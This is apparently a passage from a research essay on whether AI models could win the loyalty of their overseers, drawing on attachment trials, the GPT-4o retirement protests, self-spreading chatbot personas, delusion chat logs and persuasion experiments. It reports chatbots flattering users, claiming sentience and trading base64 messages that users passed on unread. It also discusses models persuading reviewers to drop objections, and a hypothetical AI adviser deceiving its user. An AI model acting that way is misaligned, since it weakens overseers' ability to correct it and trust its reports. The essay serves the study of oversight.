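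On average, however, relationship-seeking models did not receive significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones (p = 0.387), contrary to the simplest prediction. The moderately relationship-seeking version received the most, but the coldest version also received many, so the averages were similar. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

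The shape of the curve across the five doses was statistically significant, so the model's manner had some influence. But this was the paper's only measure that required participants to do something for the model, and on average a relationship-seeking manner did not make them more likely to do it. The gap between feeling and action seems to appear even when the action takes a few minutes and harms nobody.

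AISI has put more weight on the questionnaires. The summary of *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Anna Gausen's December 2025 talk on the institute's experiments, describes "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) gave the question behind this research as "what can AI get people to do?", and a farewell message is a very modest result by that standard.

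### Is it attachment?

In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when upset (a safe haven), explores the world more confidently because of them (a secure base) and suffers when they are apart. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, which checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against these criteria. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful ties with these systems, but found that the studies did not show true attachment. The studies also did not show addiction, which would involve things like losing control of the habit or continuing despite real harm.

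The review covers 12 studies, a set that was reconstructed after the records of the original search were lost and is not presented as complete. One of the studies relied on app reviews and a survey of 66 users. This small and mixed body of research may have failed to demonstrate attachment because few researchers have looked for it properly.

Kirk and colleagues' trial wouldn't fully meet the reviewers' standard either. It measured separation distress with one statement. Another statement, about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, comes close to measuring a safe haven, but none of the paper's attachment measures tests for a secure base. The reliance score also combined that wish with having used the model's information or advice, which people also do with a search engine. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* similarly criticises some scales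 of AI dependence because they may mix emotional with practical dependence. Mixing the two would be especially misleading in studies of overseers, many of whom need a model to do their work.

Other researchers are more willing to speak of attachment. *Human-AI attachment* cites studies in which users of Replika, a companion app, showed behaviour similar to attachment between people. The psychologist Julian De Freitas goes further, calling AI companions "hyper attachment objects". According to Harvard's summary of his argument, they reply instantly, affirm the user steadily and carry little risk of rejection. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality.

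According to the Harvard summary, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member, but users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Replika users had chosen an app designed for companionship, and many may have been looking for it. Most overseers work with systems much more like the general-purpose assistant.

Researchers also disagree about addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, treat chatbot addiction as real and divide it into escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, which in rare cases might contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. Their viewpoint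 article is based on early clinical observations, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. A few people could have serious problems even if studies of ordinary users find no addiction.

Kirk and colleagues are more cautious than the phrase "addiction-like" suggests. They point out that a larger dose of an addictive substance or activity usually strengthens dependence, whereas their largest dose put people off. They think it more likely that talking to AI takes time away from healthier activities.

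The reviewers are right that researchers use these words too loosely, but the dispute matters less for recruitment than for psychiatry. Connolly could protect Bulger for years without treating him as a secure base. An overseer who had come to value the model's company and would hate to see it withdrawn would not need a clinical disorder to leave a fault out of a report.

### Bonds and intensive interaction

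Research on converts left open whether a person can form a bond with a model. The trial partly answers this by showing that a model's manner can create at least the beginnings of an emotional tie in ordinary people, two-thirds of whom had not used AI for company or support in the previous year. The tie began to form without an introduction from a friend or relative, which most of the Nichiren Shoshu converts had.

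Participants' ties to the AI were weak on average. Separation distress averaged less than 50 out of 100 across the trial, so the typical participant slightly disagreed that they were sad. By comparison, Lofland and Stark's converts moved in together and pooled their wages.

The trial tells us less about intensive interaction, because participants had only twenty conversations of five to ten minutes each over four weeks. That is at most three hours and 20 minutes in total. A red-teamer may spend longer than that with a model in a single day, and the trial can't show what two years of full working days would do. Some effects did seem to need repeated contact. The desire for AI companionship increased, and beliefs about consciousness changed, after a month but not after one session.

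The effect on overseers could be larger or smaller than in the trial. Overseers spend far more time with models than the participants did, and newer models are much better at conversation than the one tested. But liking faded with repetition, and overseers also see much of a model's worst behaviour. A red-teamer who has just watched a model explain how to make a poison may be less likely to warm to it. Professional training might also help overseers resist, although the experts in the coin-flip trial followed their agent's lead most of the time.

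Participants rated relationship-avoiding models as just as helpful as relationship-seeking ones, and came to like them more over time. A company could therefore give a relationship-avoiding model to staff who use AI to help them review logs or code, probably without much harm to their work. This wouldn't work for red-teamers, who have to test the model that the public will use.

The biggest difference between the trial and an overseer's job is that nobody asked participants to act against a duty. They had no employer to let down and no faults to report. Kirk and colleagues did collect some evidence on influence. Each week the model talked with participants about moral dilemmas, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to stay in the study. The researchers are saving these results for a separate paper, which may show whether people who had grown attached were easier to sway.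 People evidently don't have to be attached to an AI to be influenced by it, since the AI Security Institute reports that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

Experiments with money have had mixed results. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), for each extra point of closeness people felt to a chatbot, they donated about €1 more to the charity it was promoting. This is only a correlation, and generous people may also be quicker to feel close to a chatbot. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred an AI's advice to a person's, but neither adviser changed how they divided the money.

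Many people are also glad to be talked into giving to charity, but not into hiding a fault from their employer. In a closer test, researchers would pay people to find and report a model's faults over several weeks, vary how strongly the model sought a relationship with them, and count how many known faults each group left out of its reports.

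## Users who campaigned for GPT-4o and spread AI personas

Participants in the four-week trial could do no more for their model than stay a few extra minutes and say goodbye. ChatGPT users have done much more for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and kept as the chatbot's default model for almost 15 months. When OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, thousands of people protested, and the company restored it within days. By then, other users had spent months posting manifestos on behalf of characters they believed had woken up inside the model. Few of these people had any official say over an AI system, but their actions show what people may do for a model they care about.

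### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Within hours people were posting petitions and testimonials, many under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman acknowledged the complaints, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

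The dispute continued while GPT-4o was available. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in November a member of OpenAI's technical staff, posting as "roon", called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

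On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to a newer one and preferred GPT-4o's style of conversation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, though given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available through the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

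The campaign continued after GPT-4o was retired. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, found supporters still posting in October, shortly before OpenAI was due to switch off the oldest version in the API. One of them, BlueBeba, had just proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. People have missed other models too. In November, Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported similar complaints about the retirement of that much newer model.

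BlueBeba's proposal that OpenAI publish the weights is the demand that matters most for oversight. If OpenAI did so, anyone could keep a copy and the company could never fully withdraw the model again. This may not matter much for an ageing chatbot. But if people campaigned the same way for a model its developer had withdrawn as dangerous, they would be asking the developer to give up control of it permanently.

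### What the protesters said they had lost

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave one or two reasons for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% complained that nothing else was as good.

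Lai looked more closely at 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. Of these, 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was a grief reaction caused by attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That seems too simple, because many protesters gave practical reasons, and a grieving person can still be right that the replacement does their work less well. The paper also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This is a reasonable worry about GPT-4o, whether or not the users' complaints were justified.

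The way OpenAI withdrew the model may also have mattered. Lai found that 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. About half of the posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", demanded rights, but there were only 31 of them. An employer that suddenly took a model away from an overseer who had become attached to it might likewise turn private disappointment into a grievance.

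De Freitas and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after GPT-5 arrived. According to Boles, the share of negative posts on ChatGPT forums rose from 20% to 33%. It had risen from 13% to 38% on Replika forums after a 2023 update abruptly removed erotic roleplay. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, which suggests that users were not just annoyed by a worse product. Among the ChatGPT posts that described losing an attachment, about 15% also used words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas points out that these words are not clinical assessments.

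All three studies describe people who chose to post, so they leave out users who never noticed the change or didn't mind it. Some people also posted many times. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's accounts averaged about ten posts each. Wu worked alone and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to sort the posts. So far Wu has checked only the classification of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts. The percentages are a fair guide to what the campaigners talked about, but they don't show how many of GPT-4o's users were attached to it.

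### Personas that spread through their users

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, September 2025) describes users who went further than asking for GPT-4o back. Adele Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found a pattern that began in earnest in April 2025. A user, usually of GPT-4o, would announce that their AI had "awakened", introduce it on several forums, and then post a long manifesto it had written about its own consciousness. The user posted less about their earlier interests, and the AI wrote more and more of the account's posts. Lopez calls these AI characters "spiral personas" because spirals were one of their recurring themes.

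Many of the pairs then took up a project. Some posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", files describing a particular persona so that it could reappear in a new conversation or on another company's model. Users also set up forums and websites for the personas' writings, and some campaigned for AI rights. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

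All this could happen without any model planning it. Suppose a chatbot produces a striking passage about its awakening, and the user posts it. A reader pastes the passage into their own chatbot, which continues in the same style because language models continue the text they are given. The second user posts the result. People tend to share the versions that work, so after many rounds the prompts in circulation are unusually good at producing personas that urge people to share prompts. Chain letters spread in much the same way.

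Lopez thinks this kind of accident is the most likely explanation overall, but says many cases look like the deliberate work of an agent. The main argument for an agent is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same few themes. Some users were upset to find that others had published what they thought were their own discoveries. But most of these people had been talking to the same model, and thousands of conversations with one model could easily drift towards the same themes without coordination.

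In one exchange, two users were passing messages between their personas when the conversation switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read without a decoder. Lopez decoded it and found, among other things, statements in favour of non-violence and preserving life. The users presumably no longer understood the messages they were passing on. This matters whatever caused the exchange, because an overseer who passed on a model's messages unread would help it considerably, even without wanting to.

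In the comments on Lopez's essay, one reader objected to the comparison with parasites. The reader argued that if users believed they were helping conscious beings in trouble, they were acting out of misguided altruism, and their behaviour could not be explained without considering those beliefs. Lopez agreed that altruism played a part but thought people also acted out of self-importance, which the AI had encouraged. Both explanations would be familiar from studies of converts, who often believed they were helping to save the world. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, observes that writers had mostly used the idea of a parasite to describe the personas and had not yet worked out what it predicts.

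The evidence for any of this is thin. Lopez went looking for such accounts, does not say how many there were, and found only a few transcripts. Lopez names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but does not compare these users with other people on Reddit. Because the AI wrote so many of the posts, they are weak evidence of what the account holders believed.

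### What the chat logs show

Researchers with access to private conversations can avoid some of these problems. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for disempowerment, which they say happens when a conversation leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. They could rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

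Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, Claude confirming a delusion or making up information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. This is mildly reassuring about overseers who do technical work, but less so about red-teamers who spend their days discussing feelings and values with a model.

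The rates also rose with the strength of the user's attachment. Conversations that could disempower a user were more likely to show signs of having done so if the user was strongly attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. Some people who had adopted false beliefs were convinced that the AI was conscious and that its developer was abusing it. People in the wider group with false beliefs had cancelled subscriptions, written documents and prepared public announcements, and most expressed no regret.

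Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not track whether a person who liked a model later became loyal to it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) followed individuals over many conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, but they studied only 19 people, all of whom had reported psychological harm or had relatives who did. Many came from a support group. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, and where the researchers could identify the model, most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

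All 19 users expressed friendship or love for the chatbot and treated it as a person. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may have been more likely to bring it up.

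Throughout the logs, users feared losing the chatbot. They invented rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot into a new session and to check that it was still the same one. In the worst case, a user who loved the chatbot came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and that its employees had to die. The user later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

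Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, quotes Moore as saying that chatbots seem to encourage such spirals "or at least play a role". The study can't show much more than that, because it covered only 19 people, selected for having been harmed. Better evidence is hard to get. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is working from court documents because chats with AI are usually private.

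### How training on approval rewards flattery

One explanation for this flattery is that people reward it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. The company first takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning: the model writes answers to a prompt, the company's system scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

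The weight given to each signal matters a great deal. In a made-up example, a blunt answer scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If accuracy counts for 90% of the total, the blunt answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 7.2. If accuracy counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.8 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery. Over a great many prompts, this can change the model's whole manner, even though nobody at the company asked for flattery.

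Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The company had trained it with an extra signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

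The human checks had partly worked, since some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But it did well in the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI sided with the users. This may be the most worrying part of the story for oversight, because a model does not have to win over its testers if the company gives more weight to users who already like it.

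The April update can't explain the attachment to GPT-4o, since it was available for only a few days and many users had known the model for a year. Lopez also dates the rise of the personas to before the April update, and suspects one from late March. But the same process could reward warmth, declarations of friendship or claims to have feelings, if people approve of them when rating. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

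Sharma and colleagues also found evidence that companies can resist the pressure. They tested a preference model, a second model that developers often train to predict which answers people will prefer, and whose scores they use in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used it to select from up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the full set, which suggests that such a model wouldn't add much to the problem or correct it.

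### Fellow users as the missing community

Strain, one of the four conditions from the research on converts, has more support here than in the earlier cases. The disempowerment study used people's descriptions of their troubles at the time, which avoids the problem of hindsight, and the potential for disempowerment rose steadily with users' vulnerability. But the same AI judged both vulnerability and the potential for disempowerment from the same conversations, and people in distress may simply be more likely to ask a chatbot questions that carry a risk. Turning points are harder to assess because the researchers counted major life changes as one form of vulnerability, alongside isolation and mental illness.

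The clearest turning point for the campaigners was the withdrawal of GPT-4o. It ended an old routine and gave them a reason to act, as losing a job or moving house sometimes did for converts. Because they had already grown attached to the model by then, the withdrawal can help explain their protest but not their attachment.

The protest posts and the logs of delusional users clearly show a bond with the model. They also show frequent contact, with some of those users exchanging tens of thousands of messages within a few months. Intensive interaction also requires fellow believers. Lemoine seems to have had almost none at Google, but GPT-4o's users had one another.

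In the personas' forums, users could find people who already assumed that an AI had awakened. Lopez notes that ordinary forums quickly shut down the personas' posts, which often led users to create their own forums. The #keep4o campaigners also defended one another's attachments. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 13% objected to how others portrayed the users or their relationships with AI, for instance as addicted or delusional. Wu cites a study of Reddit which found that replies from other users can make emotional support from AI seem more or less legitimate.

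So online communities may supply the human bonds that a model can't. This would also explain how a campaign for a piece of software lasted more than a year. But nobody has tested the idea properly. Wu left out replies, where most of the encouragement would be, and the chat logs contain only what people said to the chatbot. Researchers would need to follow users who had similar conversations with a model and compare whether beliefs lasted longer among those who joined a community than among those who didn't.

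If the idea is right, employers should pay attention to what overseers say to each other as well as to the model. A team channel where people share charming replies from the system they test is fairly harmless on its own. It would start to resemble the forums if colleagues explained away the faults that members raised there.

### How far these users went

Most of the campaigners had evidently passed the first of the five steps, liking, and many had reached attachment. It is harder to count those whose beliefs changed. All 19 users in the delusion study came to treat the chatbot as a person, but the researchers had excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Of the #keep4o posts that made a demand, 12% concerned rights, welfare or ethical treatment, but this category combined demands about humans with demands about AI.

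In 42% of the posts with a demand in Wu's sample, users asked for access to GPT-4o, and in 46% they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or answer for its decisions. A dissatisfied customer could make either demand, so neither is enough to show loyalty to the AI. The people who posted manifestos for a persona, or campaigned for its rights, come closer to loyalty, because they gave up time and perhaps some reputation for what they took to be the AI's interests.

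No one in these studies is known to have taken the fifth step, using their job to act on the AI's behalf. The users had no reports to soften or releases to approve. They did have some collective power. Their ratings had helped shape GPT-4o, and their protest brought it back to ChatGPT for six months, although OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its subscribers happy. None of the studies looked for OpenAI employees among the protesters, and the staff member Wu quotes wanted GPT-4o gone.

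## Experiments on how far AI can change minds

Nobody assigned GPT-4o's users to their chatbot at random, so their posts can't show how much it changed what they believed. Experiments on persuasion can measure this. Researchers tell a model to argue for a particular view, then compare the people who talked to it with people who didn't. Most of these experiments are about politics, and none of the models was instructed to win anyone's loyalty. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence about the third of the five steps, changed belief, and to a lesser extent about action.

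### The three UK experiments

The largest experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political issues, including healthcare, immigration and tax.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a statement about one issue. They then had a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for one side, and afterwards they rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

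The average effect was 9.4 points, which could move someone from 40 to 49 and still leave them slightly opposed. Among people who disagreed at the start, the average was 15.2 points. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

### What made the models more persuasive

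Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained the later one differently after that initial stage.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to move opinion most. This raised the effect of open models by 2.3 points. A small model that can run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points.

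The method resembles the preference model in the study of disempowering conversations with Claude, but it selects replies for their effect on opinion rather than for how much people like them. Few developers would deliberately train a model to persuade its own overseers, but rewarding it whenever a reviewer withdrew an objection could have much the same result.

Personalisation made surprisingly little difference. Giving a model the participant's opening opinion and reasons, or training it on details such as age and party, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. This should slightly reduce the worry that a model could find the one argument that works on a particular overseer. However, the models had only a short statement and a few facts about each participant, much less than an overseer might reveal in a year of conversation.

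Information mattered much more. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

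Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The researchers fact-checked the claims with an AI model, whose ratings they compared with those of professional fact-checkers, and 81% of all claims were rated accurate. For the later version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to focus on facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

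The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. One model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model producing many claims may run out of reliable facts and continue with weaker claims. If so, a model could mislead an overseer without planning to lie, just by giving a long, detailed explanation of why a failed test doesn't matter.

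### Comparisons with human persuaders

A nine-point effect is hard to judge without knowing how far a person could move opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, mostly on UK political issues. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points overall.

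| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

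The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants rated the slower AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and somewhat lower for making them feel understood. An employer that shortened a model's replies to its reviewers might only reduce its persuasiveness to that of a world-class debater.

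People in these conversations were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

### From opinions to actions

Oversight depends on what people do, which the same group has also studied. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants talked to a model or to a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by about 7p per person and the AI by 21p. In the earlier experiment about dividing a possible £97 prize, AI advice had no effect, so people may be easier to persuade when less money is at stake.

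Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and leave their name and email address. A persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

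The researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Helping people plan when and how to act got more signatures, as did building up from small commitments to larger ones. Combining all the strategies got the most.

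Hackenburg and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis, that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. They compare this to the difference in politics between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

If this holds for oversight, a model might be able to use facts to convince a sceptical overseer that a restriction was too strict, but might need other methods to get the overseer to act on that view. An overseer who already sympathised with the model would need much less persuading to do it a favour. That sympathy could come from the kind of attachment that a warm manner encouraged in the four-week trial, though nobody has tested attachment and persuasion together.

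### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Most of the models in these experiments argued openly for their side. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined less honest methods in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to pursue a hidden goal, using manipulative tactics with one group and avoiding deception with another. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

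The researchers counted a belief as changed if someone crossed the midpoint of the scale to the model's side, or started neutral or on that side and moved further toward the model's position. They then asked participants to act on their beliefs. People in the policy group could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus, and people in the investment group could ask for a financial adviser and stake money on their chosen strategy. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictional, as participants learned at the end.

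The model influenced people most on investments, where it beat the cards on both measures of belief and on getting people to stake money. On public policy it changed beliefs and increased petition signing, but had no significant effect on donations. On supplements it had no significant effect on either action, and the version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. So a model's success in arguing about politics may be a poor guide to how well it would persuade a safety reviewer.

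An AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30% of the model's replies about policy when the model was told to use them, and in 9% when it wasn't. Yet the instructions usually made no significant difference to the outcome. Beliefs tended to change less when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it cast other people as the enemy. No tactic was associated with action. These correlations are hard to interpret, because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. The judge also agreed with human raters on only 57% of the most difficult examples.

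Counting manipulative phrases in an overseer's transcripts would therefore give employers only a weak test of whether the overseer had changed sides. Gausen similarly points out that automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies but can't show how well those arguments work on a particular person in a particular setting.

### The sceptical case

Researchers who study AI persuasion have raised some of the strongest doubts about it. Ben Tappin, a psychologist who co-led the experiments in Science, and his colleagues note that they paid their participants. Outside a study, few people are likely to spend ten minutes seriously debating politics with a chatbot.

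Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this doubt with a chatbot they built for everyday use. Their participants, 3,160 registered voters from three US states, used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only in passing, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

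The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, the hidden persuasion would produce a shift of about 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of about 21.

The main obstacle to persuasion was a lack of opportunity. The researchers had chosen a subject that should come up easily and added features to encourage conversations about the economy, but 40% of the group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. Even assuming the chatbot had no influence on those people, its effect on the rest was only about 0.06 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

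The effects also mostly fade within a year, so they fall well short of conversion. In the comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months.

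Finally, the actions were easy. Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus requires very little sacrifice and no betrayal of anyone. The experiments did not measure loyalty to the AI or willingness to break a rule for it.

### Paid, trained and forewarned

The doubt about attention hardly applies to paid overseers, and an AI system also has far more opportunities to persuade them. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for basic income to come up, but an overseer's work is about the AI system all day. A reviewer may ask a coding agent to explain why it made a change, and the answer is also an argument for approving the change.

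Fading also matters less if the model can argue its case again the next day. But it is unclear whether repetition would make the effect grow. Velez and colleagues saw no clear increase over the eight weeks, but basic income came up in only two or three of each participant's conversations on average, which is too few to show what daily argument would do.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a different reply to the sceptics, comparing future AI systems to a trusted adviser instead of a salesman. In its example, a busy politician's AI gives good advice for months and then falsely warns that a human adviser is disloyal. The politician has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the AI's other claims. When the politician asks for evidence that the adviser is loyal, the AI offers only the weakest. The essay assumes that the AI is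 very capable and is trying to deceive, and it doesn't predict that people would believe absurdities.

The field experiment is some evidence against this. Participants' trust in the chatbot had risen slightly before the persuasion began, yet the chatbot had very little influence on their politics. But they mostly used it for other things, such as planning trips, which gave them little reason to treat it as an authority on basic income. An overseer relies on a model for the same kind of work they are judging. The coin-flip trial is a closer comparison because the agent was helping analysts with the same choices it influenced. The analysts usually followed it.

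Training and warnings should help overseers, but probably less than their employers hope. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In their own experiments, the AI still outperformed human persuaders among people who knew more about the issue, though by a smaller margin (5.4 points, compared with 7.0).

Overseers' best protection may be that they can check a model's claims. Participants in the political experiments had to judge dozens of claims within 15 minutes, with no particular reason to get the answers right. A tester who hears that a failure was a harmless accident can rerun the test or ask a colleague to read the log. This only helps if overseers have time to check and don't use the same model to do it.

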